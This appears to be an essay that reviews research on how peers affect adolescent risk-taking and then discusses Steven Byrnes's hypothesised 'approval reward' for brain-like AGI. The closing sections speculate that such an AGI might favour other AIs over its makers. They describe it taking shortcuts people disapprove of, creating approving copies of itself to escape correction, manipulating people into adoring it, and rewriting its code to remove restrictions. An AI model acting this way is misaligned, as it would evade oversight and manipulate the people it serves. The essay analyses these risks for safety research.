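Averaged over delays from a day to a year, that sum was $768 for students who were alone and $657 for those who thought someone was watching. Researchers often summarize such choices with the formula

value today = delayed amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

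where a higher k means more impatience. The average k was 0.0053 alone and 0.0136 with an observer. If we count the delay in days, $1,000 in a month would be worth about $863 today to someone with the first value and $710 to someone with the second.

Distraction doesn't explain this well. Distracted students should contradict themselves more, for example by valuing $1,000 in six months above $1,000 in one month. Weigard and colleagues counted such contradictions and found no difference between the groups. The desire for approval is harder to rule out. The students knew almost nothing about the observer's tastes, but they knew about students in general, and some may have felt that waiting a year for money looks dull. Still, choosing an imaginary $500 today seems an unlikely way to try to impress a stranger, so the result probably favours the first row of the table.

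Estimates of the effect's size vary. Weigard and colleagues got an effect size (d) of 0.74. In an earlier experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, with about 100 students and two real friends sitting beside the participant, d was 0.40. Silva, Chein and Steinberg (2016), in *Adolescents in Peer Groups Make More Prudent Decisions*, compared 195 young men who were either alone or with three peers, and d was 0.29. Three experiments with different audiences don't prove much, but when an effect shrinks as samples grow, the estimates from the first small samples were often too high.

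Peers can increase adolescents' risk-taking even when the odds are known. Silva and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Smith, Chein and Steinberg in which adolescents were told their chances of winning and losing. Those who believed that an unknown peer was watching gambled more, especially when they were likely to lose. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that peers make rewards more attractive. If an audience made prizes more attractive, it should add most to the appeal of bets with a good chance of paying out, whereas a reward for daring would apply equally to bad bets. But most people may take good bets anyway, which would leave an audience little room to increase gambling on them.

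*The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* describes another experiment, a card-guessing game in which players had almost nothing to decide. Some trials carried a reward, and adolescents and adults played both alone and in front of peers. Smith, Steinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Age Differences in the Impact of Peers*, found that an audience increased activity in adolescents' reward areas. Guessing a card takes no courage, so this result counts against the idea that friends matter only because they admire daring. But winning in front of friends can be more fun than winning alone because they see it, and that pleasure is at least close to approval.

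Mice give a cleaner test because they presumably don't drink to win each other's approval. Logue and colleagues reported in 2014 that adolescent mice drank more alcohol with companions of their own age than alone, and that adult mice did not. So company can increase the appeal or consumption of a reward without anything much like approval. The young mice could also have been copying each other or have been more active in company. The result doesn't show that a 16-year-old with friends in the car is indifferent to their opinion.

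### Adults in the room and in the car

If peers act as a general stimulant, the driver's response shouldn't depend much on what the peers want. Replacing a friend with an adult helps test this, because most teenagers expect an adult to prefer caution.

The US Army paid for Silva and colleagues' experiment because it wanted to know how to group soldiers into four-man combat teams. The participants were men aged 18 to 22, mostly college students. Some played Stoplight alone, some in front of three men their age, and some in front of two men their age and a graduate student between 25 and 30. Each group had ten minutes to chat first. The graduate student mentioned that he was one when he introduced himself, and he had instructions not to give advice.

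Men with three peers took more risks than men who were alone (d = 0.61). The difference from playing alone almost vanished (d = 0.03) when the graduate student, a 27-year-old with no authority over anyone, just sat in the room.

His presence may not explain the whole effect. He took the place of a peer, so there was also one fewer peer watching. The researchers ran his condition after the other two, so participants weren't randomly assigned to it. They had also told the group that each observer's $15 bonus depended on the driver's performance. Drivers who stopped at every light might have felt they were costing their friends money, which is quite different from just being watched.

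The same men chose between money now and $1,000 later. The delayed money was worth an average of $588 today to men who were alone, $534 to men with three peers and $566 to men with the graduate student present. Silva and colleagues conclude that the graduate student removed the effect of peers on impatience as well, but the last two figures don't differ reliably (p = 0.13). Impatience and risk-taking were also nearly unrelated (r = 0.085), whereas we'd expect the most impatient men to run more lights if peers make people reckless by making them want rewards immediately.

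Silva and colleagues consider whether the men were managing impressions by acting boldly in front of their peers and cautiously in front of the older man. They doubt that this explains the choices about money. But it would explain the driving quite well, which is where the older man's effect was clear.

In 2015, Telzer, Ichien and Qu, whom Silva and colleagues cite, found that teenagers took fewer risks with their mother present than alone. The researchers described her effect as redirecting reward sensitivity "toward safe behavior". This is difficult to explain if an audience simply amplifies every reward. It makes more sense if part of the reward depends on what the person watching will think. But a mother's presence can also remind a teenager of danger, or of who pays the insurance, even if the teenager doesn't care about approval at that moment.

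Crash records show something similar on real roads. According to Silva and colleagues, crash rates are higher for teenagers who carry teenage passengers than for teenagers driving alone or adults with passengers. Other research found that adolescents take more risks when they are with peers than when they are with older people. Temple University's press release *Study finds presence of peers heightens teen sensitivity to rewards* (2011) includes the widely circulated figure that teenagers are five times as likely to have an accident in a group as when driving alone, but it gives no source, so the figure is best ignored.

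Comparisons of crash risk need to account for how far people drive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teenagers have 60 crashes in 4 million miles alone and 30 crashes in 1 million miles with friends. They have fewer crashes with friends, but the rate is twice as high, at 30 per million miles instead of 15. Ouimet and colleagues (2010), one of the sources for the claim about passengers, used a national travel survey to estimate the relative risk of a fatal crash with different passengers.

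Even a correct rate doesn't isolate the effect of being watched. Teenagers often drive with friends on Saturday nights and with their mothers on Sunday mornings, so the trips differ in more than who is in the car. Reckless drivers may also be more likely to fill the car. Friends who are singing will distract a driver whether or not she wants to impress them, and a father in the passenger seat can tell her to slow down. The records are a good reason to worry about a 17-year-old with a full car, but we can't tell from them which of these things makes it dangerous.

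### Replications

Defoe and colleagues ran the largest direct test of the Stoplight effect among younger teenagers, with 327 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16. Pupils played either alone or in groups of three same-sex classmates, who took turns and could talk. The fastest player in each school would win a prize. Pupils ran 33.9% of yellow lights with peers and 33.5% without them (d = 0.02). The effect was no larger in the younger pupils than in the older ones, although the age gap may have been too small to show a difference.

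This null result has some caveats. Most of the pupils who played "alone" were in a classroom with others, each at a separate computer with headphones on. Defoe and colleagues later tested a smaller group who were actually alone, and peers still made no difference. Only 79 of the 120 pupils in the peer condition finished the game, mainly because some schools ran out of time, so most of those due to play third are missing from the data.

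Boys ran more lights than girls when peers were present, but not when alone. Peers seemed to push boys towards risk and girls away from it, though neither change was significant on its own. Defoe and colleagues suggest that boys gain status from taking risks in front of other boys, or that the girls' groups mostly discouraged risk. Under either explanation, the audience's values matter. If peers made rewards more appealing in general, boys and girls should have shifted in the same direction.

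Earlier experiments that Defoe and colleagues review had results just as mixed. Kretsch and Harden also found no overall peer effect with Stoplight. In a balloon game, de Boer and colleagues found that boys took more risks than girls with peers present but not alone. A later experiment with the same game and computer-generated peers did not find this difference. Somerville and colleagues (2019) found that being monitored by a peer increased risk-taking more among younger adolescents when the task was calm and deliberate, but more among older ones when it was exciting.

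*Explore with Me* reports that young people were more cautious when they believed a peer was watching, the opposite of the usual effect. Its 184 participants, aged 8 to 18, pumped up a balloon on a screen. Each pump increased their reward, but they lost the reward if the balloon burst. They played once alone and once with an imaginary peer who they believed was watching online. With the peer, they were also more inclined to explore different options. A 13-year-old who experiments in front of a friend can therefore end up in trouble without having wanted to do something dangerous.

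The best summary is *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022), a meta-analysis of 53 reports with more than 5,000 participants. On average, being watched by peers increased risky decisions by 0.16 standard deviations. If we picked one observed and one unobserved adolescent at random, the observed one would take more risks about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% if observation had no effect.

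The effects varied widely around the average. About 83% of the variation between results came from real differences in the effects rather than chance in who took part. The estimated variance of the true effects was 0.078, so their standard deviation was about 0.28. If they follow a bell curve, most lie between −0.39 and 0.71, and more than a quarter are below zero. On those numbers, the results for the cautious Dutch girls and the balloon players aren't unusual. An audience of peers probably makes adolescents more careful in quite a few situations.

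In the meta-analysis, the effect was significant only when the peers also expressed a preference for risk. This comparison is close to the test in the table's middle column, and its result favours approval over a general increase in the value of rewards as the explanation. Similarly, *Meta-analysis*, an article on how researchers use such reviews, notes that research on small groups had long ago found that groups shift people's choices in whichever direction the group values, and had explained this by normative pressure. But friends who say they like risk also provide information, and their example may make running the light seem less dangerous. In *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence*, peers' example also had a larger effect than their mere presence.

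The peers' apparent preferences also help to reconcile the experiments. In Silva and colleagues' study, where the effect was large, the observers stood to gain if the driver was fast. Gardner and Steinberg let the peers talk. In Weigard and colleagues' study, nobody expressed a preference, but there was still an effect on impatience, though not on risk.

Researchers have since started to vary what a friend has at stake. In *Social Contexts Requiring Adjudication Self- and Peer-Interest Differentially Alter Risk Preferences*, participants chose between safe and risky options knowing that a real friend would get either the same outcome or the opposite one. The friend watched only some of the time. This design can separate wanting a friend to do well from wanting to be seen, which the driving games could not do.

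Peers do sometimes make adolescents take more risks by watching them, mostly when the peers seem to want them to. The stronger claim, that the mere presence of peers does this by sensitizing the reward system, rests on small brain-scanning studies and a few experiments with students who were legally adults. It may still be right about part of the effect, because the results from the mice and the card game are hard to explain otherwise.

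### Friends present, parents absent

Nearly all of these experiments compare teenagers who are with peers to teenagers who are alone. They can show that friends matter, for example that a teenager drives faster with friends in the car, but not whether her parents' opinion matters less to her than it used to.

In the social pull formula, someone's presence changes n, because it forces the driver to think about that person's reaction. It needn't change w. Suppose a 17-year-old approaches a yellow light, and n is 1 for anyone whose reaction she has in mind and 0 for everyone else. Each friend has a w of 4 and mildly approves of running the light (a = +2). Her mother has a w of 5 and strongly disapproves (a = −3).

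| Who is on her mind | Friends | Mother | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends in the back seat | +16 | 0 | +16 |
| Her mother beside her | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Two friends and her mother | +16 | −15 | +1 |

She runs the light when she is with her friends, although her mother's approval counts for more than either friend's in every row, and she stops when her mother is there. In the last row, her friends' influence and her mother's nearly cancel, much as the older man's presence seemed to cancel the peers' effect in Silva and colleagues' experiment.

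If anything, the experiments with adults present are evidence that adults keep some of their influence. In Telzer and colleagues' experiment, teenagers were more careful when their mothers were there. To find out whether this influence declines with age, researchers would have to compare the effect of a watching parent on children of 9, 13 and 17. Even a decline would be ambiguous, because the parents' behavior may have changed too. A mother who trusts her daughter's driving looks less worried at junctions, which gives her daughter less to react to.

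The timing also doesn't fit the idea that friends have this effect because parents' approval has come to matter less. In Furman and Buhrmester's ratings, most of the fall in mothers' support had happened by seventh grade, at about 12. Being watched by peers still affects men of 20, but in the driving experiments the effect is weak or absent in people over 24. For the idea to be right, parents' approval would have to regain its importance in their children's mid-20s. It seems more likely that people of 25 are just less excited about having their friends watch them play a video game.

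## How an approval reward would work in a brain-like AGI

The experiments on peers don't explain why a friend's approval feels good. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks people have an innate mechanism for it, which he calls approval reward. In his account, people feel pleasure when someone they like or admire seems to feel good about them, and displeasure when that person seems to feel bad about them. He is considering whether engineers should build something similar into a brain-like AGI. Nobody has built such an AGI or found the brain circuit he describes, so everything below is a hypothesis.

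### A learner with built-in rewards

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge and builds its whole picture of the world from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works by rules set by the genes. For example, it sends a reward when a hungry person eats and a penalty when she is in pain.

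In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses "reward" for a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese triggers this signal in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself isn't a reward. An idea that is active just before a reward comes to seem good, and so becomes a desire. The desire fades if the rewards stop. On this view, a girl's wish for blue hair is learned. Her genes give her a few dozen innate drives, and she learns from experience that blue hair satisfies one of them.

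A brain-like AGI would learn in much the same way, but programmers would write its reward function, the rule that determines what triggers a reward. Byrnes thinks this is their best chance to influence what the AGI wants. Since some people grow up to be kind and honest, he looks for ideas in the drives that may have made them so. He doesn't want to copy those drives exactly. An AGI wouldn't grow up in a human body or at human speed, so the same rewards might lead to different behaviour. He also notes in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that he doesn't necessarily want AGIs to seek status.

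He wants approval reward mainly to counterbalance sympathy reward, the pleasure of seeing other people happy. A powerful AGI with only sympathy reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Most people would be appalled, so an AGI that also cared about their approval would have a reason not to do it.

*Act-based approval-directed agents* describes an earlier proposal for guiding AIs by approval. In the 2010s, Paul Christiano proposed AIs that would do only what their human supervisors would want them to do. Byrnes thinks the training methods Christiano had in mind wouldn't work very well.

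### From a friend's smile to a reward

Genes can't specify in advance what approval will look like. When a friend tells the older sister "That's so you", she understands the remark through patterns of brain activity she has learned over her lifetime. These patterns have to trigger an innate reaction in the hypothalamus, which can't interpret the remark itself. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose the sister walks into class with her new blue streak in her hair, and her best friend turns round and looks her in the eye.

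1. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to the face and the eye contact, and signal that she is dealing with a person.
2. For a fraction of a second, her brain stops attending to her own bodily feelings. Whatever feelings the cortex represents at that moment are the ones she associates with her friend.
3. A predictor that learned to recognize pleasure from her own past feelings now responds to her friend's apparent delight.
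4. Because she classes the other girl as a friend, the delight feels good. If she classed her as an enemy, it would feel bad.
5. Her arousal, meaning how alert and keyed up she is on meeting this person, makes the reward larger or smaller. It is higher when the encounter matters more to her.

These steps work the same way whether or not the friend is pleased about her in particular. The same circuit would make her glad to see the friend enjoying a sandwich, which is sympathy. According to Byrnes, the circuit also produces a desire for approval because it tends to fire most strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. So she mostly learns to want people to feel good about her.

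If this is right, the balance between sympathy and the desire for approval depends on when the circuit fires. Byrnes predicts that people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status than compassion, because only direct attention from others is strong enough to set off their circuit. He hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

He is confident about the division between learning and steering, but calls his specific accounts of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". A later preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its title.

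The circuit also has to work when the friend isn't there. Byrnes compares this to fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider triggered a penalty, a frightened person would soon learn to feel better by closing her eyes. In his model, the predictors also respond to the thought of a spider, so the penalty continues. Similarly, the sister can get a small reward at home by imagining her friend's face.

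### Approval weight and imagined audiences

Steps 4 and 5 suggest a way to split up the approval weight in the social pull formula, although Byrnes doesn't write it as an equation:

w = f × s

Here f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, s is how much an encounter with that person seems to matter, and a represents how pleased or displeased they seem.

Byrnes used to think that we want people's approval to the extent that we like or admire them. He now thinks it depends on the stakes, as long as we don't see the person as an enemy, so a boss we only mildly like can have a large w. His own son, for example, craved his parents' admiration at age 9 but hardly cared about that of a 4-year-old who idolized him. The girls in the volunteering experiment also fit the newer view better, since they seemed to follow popular classmates, even disliked ones, though that result was borderline. Byrnes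 calls the people whose approval counts most "friends and idols".

Imagined reactions add to n. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people imagined how they look to others 10,000 times a day, or about once every six waking seconds, mostly without noticing, though that number is a guess. He also thinks an imagined reaction gives a much weaker reward than a real one, so it should count for less. Suppose the sister sees a friend 10 times a week and imagines the friend's reaction 2,000 times a week, and each imagined reaction is worth 1% of a real one. The imagined reactions then count as 20 encounters on top of the 10 real ones, or two-thirds of n.

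### From rewards to norms and pride

At first, a child learns from approval reward to do things that please the people around her and to avoid blame. With experience, she also learns which kinds of behaviour her friends and idols generally admire, and begins to follow their norms even when none of them is present.

On this account, pride is largely approval that we give ourselves by imagining an audience. A girl whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when she puts hers on, because she half-pictures their reaction. Similarly, when someone important to Byrnes praises one of his blog posts, he wants to reread it, and he thinks he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

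The approval reward also affects which desires people regard as their own. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. He will probably see the one his friends admire as what he really wants and the other as a bad habit. According to Byrnes, thoughts about ourselves resemble seeing ourselves from outside, so whether they feel good or bad depends partly on what others would think.

Approval reward doesn't explain as easily why people punish those who break norms. Mocking someone's skinny jeans wins approval only if the audience already takes mockery as a sign of loyalty to baggy ones. Byrnes suggests that this punishment starts with ordinary anger at people who get in our way. Once everyone has learned that people get angry about things they care about, a girl can show her friends that she cares about a norm by getting angry at people who break it. This is plausible, but he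 admits he hasn't worked out the first step in detail.

### Why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds

Byrnes's example of the adolescent shift is a 13-year-old who finds 40-year-olds embarrassing and irrelevant, and 17-year-olds impressive and important. She copies the older teenagers' norms and ignores those of the 40-year-olds, or makes a show of breaking them. He thinks the same drive that made her want her parents' approval at 5 now responds to different people, so she doesn't need a special drive to turn away from them.

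Suppose that for the 10-year-old sister, f is 1 for everyone and s is 3 for each parent and 2 for each friend. These give the weights from the original example, with a total pull of −40, so she leaves her hair alone. By 15, her friends decide whether she has anyone to sit with at lunch, and their s has risen to 4. The total is now +40, although the circuit hasn't changed and her parents matter as much as before.

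The parents' weight could also become negative. If she is so angry with her father that his f is −0.5, and his s is still 3, his w is −1.5, so his approval of something counts against it. But a teenager may break adults' rules in front of her friends just because they enjoy watching, without treating adults as enemies. In that case, the change is in her friends' a.

It is less clear why the stakes change when they do. Byrnes argues in *Heritability* that children idolize older children because the older ones do things worth learning soon. But that applies about as well to a 6-year-old watching 10-year-olds as to a 13-year-old watching 17-year-olds, so something else must change around puberty. Perhaps parents have less power over a child's day, or the child's brain reacts more strongly to certain people. Sex hormones could cause the second change by raising arousal in the company of other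 teenagers, so biology may set the timing even if no separate drive exists.

The example also exaggerates how much teenagers dismiss adults. The 16- to 18-year-old students in Welborn and colleagues' study still followed their parents' opinions more than their schoolmates'. A single w for each person also can't explain why adolescents follow parents on some topics and peers on others. But Byrnes thinks the same person can feel like a friend when we think about one side of them and like an enemy when we think about another. A mother's f might then be high when her daughter asks about college and low when they discuss clothes.

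### How disapproval loses its force

*Social drives 1* lists five ways another person's suffering can fail to trigger sympathy, and Byrnes thinks disapproval can fail to hurt in the same ways. The table applies them to a girl whose mother dislikes her blue hair and adds his example of finding new friends.

| How disapproval loses its force | What the girl might do | What changes in the formula |
|---|---|---|
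| She doesn't think about the other person | Leave the house before her mother is up | Her mother's n falls |
| She doesn't see her as a person with feelings | Think of her as a machine that issues rules | Her mother's w falls to about zero |
| She sees her as an enemy | Enjoy how annoyed her mother is | Her mother's w becomes negative |
| She sees her as unimportant | Decide that her mother's taste in hair doesn't matter | Her mother's w shrinks |
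| She misreads the reaction | Take "That's certainly bright" as a compliment | The a she perceives rises |
| She finds people who approve | Spend her weekends with friends who love blue hair | The new friends' n rises |

These things can happen by accident, but people also have a motive to bring them about, because disapproval is unpleasant. Byrnes uses this to explain why powerful people often end up surrounded by flatterers. They can choose their company, and they choose people whose reactions feel good. Teenagers have less choice than powerful people, but far more than they had at 6.

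Approval reward doesn't depend entirely on other people finding out what someone did. Byrnes compares the discomfort of breaking a norm in private to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't escape doesn't immediately remove the anxiety. He still expects people to break norms more often when they are confident that nobody will know.

### Two routes to pride in a virtue

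To be trustworthy, an AGI would need to take pride in the right things, such as honesty. Byrnes describes two ways a person comes to be proud of something, using the example of Bob, who becomes a wine connoisseur.

In the person-first route, Bob admires people who love wine. They are pleased when he talks about it, which rewards him, and he eventually feels proud of his expertise even when he is alone. In the desire-first route, Bob starts by loving wine. People who share his enthusiasm excite him, so he comes to admire them, and then imagines their approval when he opens a good bottle. His own enjoyment may also lead him to imagine that others share it. Byrnes compares this to an 8-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game and is delighted afterwards, even though the adult has said he doesn't care.

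Among adolescents, the person-first route would show up as influence, as when a girl takes up skateboarding because she admires skateboarders. The desire-first route would show up as selection, as when a girl who already loves skateboarding looks for friends who skate.

For an AGI, Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. With the person-first route, programmers could choose whose approval counts but couldn't control what the AGI learned to do to win it. Suppose a supervisor approves of 100 answers, of which 90 are honest and 10 only sound honest. Sounding honest would then predict approval better than being honest, because all 100 approved answers sounded honest. Byrnes also thinks an AGI would find it easier to learn how it comes across, because that predicts a person's immediate reaction. The AGI might end up lying whenever a lie would win approval.

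He would instead give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He hopes that, through the desire-first route, it would come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth, even with people who didn't want to hear it. It would still need some wish for real people's approval, since they are the ones it is supposed to share the truth with.

The weak point is the step from enjoying the truth to telling it. A con artist can dislike being confused as much as a detective does and still deceive other people. Byrnes relies on spillover between one's own feelings and imagined feelings to connect the two, but he is unsure how that spillover works. The plan is his favourite, but he expects it to fail. He compares it to a needlessly complicated Rube Goldberg machine and acknowledges that it would copy part of his own temperament.

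To build any version of approval reward, programmers would need a way to pick out the AGI's learned concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans towards using interpretability, which is research into what an AI system's internal activity represents. Ordinary face and speech recognition software could detect when the AGI was dealing with a person. Programmers could also fix f above zero so that nobody ever became an enemy. That would remove the pleasure of annoying people, but s could still fall, so the AGI might regard someone as a friend without caring much what they thought. Byrnes also worries that an AGI without spite might misread spite in others, since the circuit uses one's own feelings to interpret other people's.

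### How well it fits the human evidence

Approval reward explains well why teenagers took fewer risks in front of their mothers and more in front of peers who seemed to favour risk. It can explain why adolescent mice drink more alcohol when other mice are present only if mice care about each other's approval.

It also leaves out informational influence, so the decline with age in how far strangers' ratings sway people tells us little about approval reward.

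The evidence on autism is mixed. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, so their circuit seldom fires while someone is thinking about them, and they develop a weaker desire for approval. This would fit with autistic children keeping their mothers' accents. But a peer's positive response affected brain connectivity similarly in autistic and non-autistic adolescents, and Abrams believes autistic teenagers want friends.

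The largest omission is Harris's socialization system, which averages over the members of a social category. A brain-like learner could work out the average without any reward, because in Byrnes's model the cortex also learns by predicting what it will see and hear. But knowing how the typical girl talks doesn't give a child a reason to talk that way. Harris thinks classing herself as a girl is enough, whereas in Byrnes's model the reason would usually be that someone she admires, real or imagined, would think well of her for it.

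The two accounts make different predictions about a girl who comes to see the classmates who reject her as enemies. Their w is then negative, so approval reward should push her away from their clothes and slang, whereas Harris would expect her to pick these up anyway. Researchers could test this by following rejected children for a year or two and comparing those who still admire the group with those who have come to hate it. If both adopt the group's habits equally, approval reward can't be the main way children acquire norms. In that case, an AGI might also take on the habits of whatever group it classed itself with, with or without an approval reward.

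## Whether such an AGI would turn from its creators to other AIs

An AGI with an approval reward would probably start out among the people who built it, as a child starts out among her family. Later it might deal mostly with other AI systems, its peers. In Byrnes's account, the same innate reward responds to parents at 5 and to older teenagers at 13, so the reward alone wouldn't keep an AGI seeking its creators' approval. Whether it came to seek other AIs' approval instead would depend on which causes of the human shift it shared.

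### A timetable like puberty

In people, puberty or brain maturation probably makes some kinds of new company more rewarding. An AGI wouldn't have hormones, so other AIs' approval wouldn't become more rewarding at a certain age unless somebody programmed it to, and it is hard to see why anybody would. This timing may also have evolved in animals partly to prevent mating with relatives, a reason that doesn't apply to software.

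Programmers might create a timetable by accident, though. Engineers often lower the learning rate as they train a system, so that later experience changes it less. This would favour an AGI's creators, since it would learn most about company while it was still dealing with humans. Suppose it expects a reaction worth 2 from other AIs and then keeps getting reactions worth 6. With the older sister's learning rate of 0.25, its expectation would rise to about 5.8 after ten encounters. With a rate of 0.01, it would rise only to about 2.4. But even at the lower rate, the expectation would be practically 6 after 1,000 encounters, which an AGI that dealt with other AIs all day might have in a single morning.

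An AGI's social environment could also change on a schedule. A developer may well train it with human supervisors first and put it to work alongside other AIs later. This would be a bit like starting secondary school, where a child can come to enjoy new people's company even without hormonal changes.

### More time among peers

Adolescents spend less time with their families than children do, but they talk with their parents about as much. An AGI, by contrast, could end up communicating far more with other AIs than with people. Byrnes imagines AGIs that think 100 times faster than people. If a human colleague took a minute to reply, the wait would seem like 100 minutes to such an AGI, and it could exchange many messages with other AIs while it waited.

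The social pull formula shows how this might affect an AGI's choices. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AGI has 20 exchanges a day with people and 2,000 with other AIs, and that w is 10 for a person's approval and 1 for an AI's. The AGI is considering a shortcut that people mildly disapprove of (a = −1) and AIs mildly approve of (a = +1). People contribute 20 × 10 × (−1) = −200, and AIs contribute 2,000 × 1 × 1 = +2,000. The AGI takes the shortcut, even though each person's reaction counts ten times as much as each AI's.

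| Assumption | People | Other AIs | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −200 | +2,000 | +1,800 |
| People disapprove strongly (a = −3) | −600 | +2,000 | +1,400 |
| Pull grows with the square root of n | −45 | +45 | 0 |
| The AGI also imagines a person's reaction at every exchange with an AI, worth 10% of a real one | −2,200 | +2,000 | −200 |
| AIs don't trigger the reward (w = 0) | −200 | 0 | −200 |

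Strong human disapproval doesn't change the outcome. The third row is more encouraging and perhaps more realistic, because Latané found that each additional source of influence adds less than the last. If pull grows with the square root of the number of contacts, a hundredfold difference in contacts exactly offsets a tenfold difference in weight.

The fourth row depends on how vividly the AGI imagines people. If it pictured someone's reaction during each of its 2,000 exchanges with AIs, and each imagined reaction counted a tenth as much as a real one, its n for people would rise from 20 to 220. The pulls toward people and AIs would balance if an imagined reaction counted 9% as much as a real one. At 1%, the total pull would still be +1,600, toward the AIs. An AGI could therefore resist a huge majority of AIs if it had really absorbed its makers' point of view, but not if it thought of people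 only when they wrote to it.

The formula also adds up a whole day's exchanges, whereas an AGI deciding whether to take one shortcut may have only one or two reactions in mind. Similarly, a 17-year-old driving with her mother in the passenger seat isn't thinking about how many friends she saw that week. Adding up the exchanges makes more sense for modeling what the AGI learns over time. If people and AIs approved of the AGI equally strongly, about 91% of its approval reward would come from AIs. Most of what it learned about pleasing others would be about pleasing AIs, and it could pick up habits that people dislike without caring less about any one person's approval.

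### Peers as more useful models

Byrnes thinks that children idolize older children because the older ones do things that the younger ones would benefit from learning soon. Other AIs could be even more useful to an AGI. For example, an AI that divided a job among 50 copies of itself last week could tell the AGI much more about how to do that than an experienced human manager could.

At first this would only be informational influence. But Byrnes's desire-first route, by which the wine lover in his example comes to admire other wine lovers, could turn that influence into a wish for approval. His favourite design uses the same route to turn an innate delight in understanding into honesty. If another AI kept clearing up things that no person could explain, the AGI would have good reason to admire that AI more than its makers. The delight in understanding that is supposed to make the AGI honest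 with people might therefore also speed up its turn towards AIs.

People would still know more than other AIs about at least one subject, namely what people want. An AGI might then consult people about that and other AIs about nearly everything else, much as a teenager asks her parents about college but not about shoes. How well this worked for us would depend on which decisions it brought to people. In Smetana's research, adolescents come to see more and more questions as their own business, and an AGI that did the same would ask people's opinion less and less, even if it still valued the answers it got.

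### Identifying with one's own kind

In Harris's theory, a child can take on the norms of the category she puts herself in without wanting anyone's approval. An AGI that had learned from human books could see itself as an assistant, a member of a research team, or an AI. If people and AIs worked side by side and often disagreed, "AI" would probably become the obvious category. Among AIs alone, finer distinctions might matter more, such as which company made each one.

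The worrying possibility is that a group of AIs would define itself by contrast with people, as Harris thinks teenagers do with adults. The group might then come to value whatever people don't do, and human disapproval would make an act more attractive to it.

An AGI probably would not have the motive behind this, because programmers could leave out attachment to a group and hostility to strangers. A general-purpose learner could still work out what the typical AI does, but it would need some reason to do the same. Of all the causes, this one depends most on whether children adopt a group's habits just because they class themselves as members, which is still disputed.

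### Escape from disapproval

Human supervisors have to point out an AGI's mistakes, so it would probably hear more disapproval from people than from AIs whose job wasn't to correct it. If disapproval is unpleasant, the AGI has a motive to spend its time elsewhere. A girl whose parents dislike her blue hair has to find friends who like it, and the powerful people Byrnes describes, who end up surrounded by flatterers, have to choose them from the people available. An AGI might be able to create its own approving company by starting copies of itself or by training a new system to approve of whatever it does.

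An AGI that wanted human approval badly enough could also change the humans. Byrnes worries that a superintelligent AI with an ordinary wish for status would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than anyone has ever adored anything. That AGI wouldn't have turned away from its creators. In the formula, people's w would be as high as ever, and the AGI would have raised their a. So keeping an AGI's attention permanently on human approval would prevent only one of the ways this could go wrong.

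### Tying the reward to people

Unlike a child's parents, the AGI's designers decide what triggers its reward. They could trigger it with software that recognizes human faces and voices, which would make w zero for other AIs, as in the last row of the table. Having a hundred times as many contacts with other AIs would then make no difference.

But such detectors only start the learning. People's social feelings spread to things with no face or voice, even stick figures, and Byrnes notes that someone can care how a cartoon character would judge him. An AI that jokes, complains and asks for help is much more like a colleague than a stick figure is, so an AGI's learned concept of a person could easily come to include it. Some AIs will also have realistic faces and voices, which would trigger a simple detector.

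A stricter detector could also miss much of the supervisors' feedback, since they may send it as typed text, which has no face or voice either. A reward that did respond to text could also be triggered by text that another AI wrote.

The people around us can also change whom we count as a person. In one of Byrnes's examples, someone who sees bees as little automatons starts to care about them because his friends do. An AGI whose human colleagues treated AIs as people might learn to do the same for their approval. Byrnes also thinks we are constantly deciding, mostly without noticing, whether to take in another person's feelings or shut them out, and that we tend to do whichever feels better. The AGI might therefore have its own motive for treating AIs as people, since taking in the feelings of an AI that admired it would feel pretty good.

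Programmers could make the reward respond only to a fixed list of named people, rather than to people in general, and use passwords to confirm who was speaking. This would stop another AI from triggering the reward directly. But the reward also has to work when the AGI merely imagines someone's reaction, and what it imagines depends on concepts that keep changing as it learns. According to Byrnes, if programmers let the AGI's gut reactions keep updating, it may learn to game the signal that updates them, but if they stop the updates, early reactions may misfire in unforeseen situations. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable but recognizes that one of them has to happen.

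A capable AGI might also rewrite its own code, or build a successor without the list. Byrnes expects that an AGI with the motives he proposes would choose to keep them, if his plans work at all, but admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

An imperfect restriction could still help a lot. In the first row of the table, people would win if the AIs' w fell below 0.1. Parents, by contrast, can move house or forbid a friendship, but they can't reduce how much their daughter enjoys a friend's good opinion.

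### An AGI with no peers

Such an AGI might have no other AIs worth turning to. Byrnes mostly has in mind a future in which one superintelligent system ends up in control, and that system would have no peers in the ordinary sense.

An AGI could run as many copies, however, and these might count as peers. In Byrnes's circuit, we guess what others feel partly from what we would feel ourselves, and an AGI's guess about a copy would nearly always be right. Praise from a copy would give the AGI little new information, because the copy would like the same things, but it might still feel good. If pride comes from imagining an audience, as Byrnes thinks, the copies would be a real audience. Copies with different jobs might also become less alike, as Harris expects of identical twins in one group, and so more like ordinary peers.

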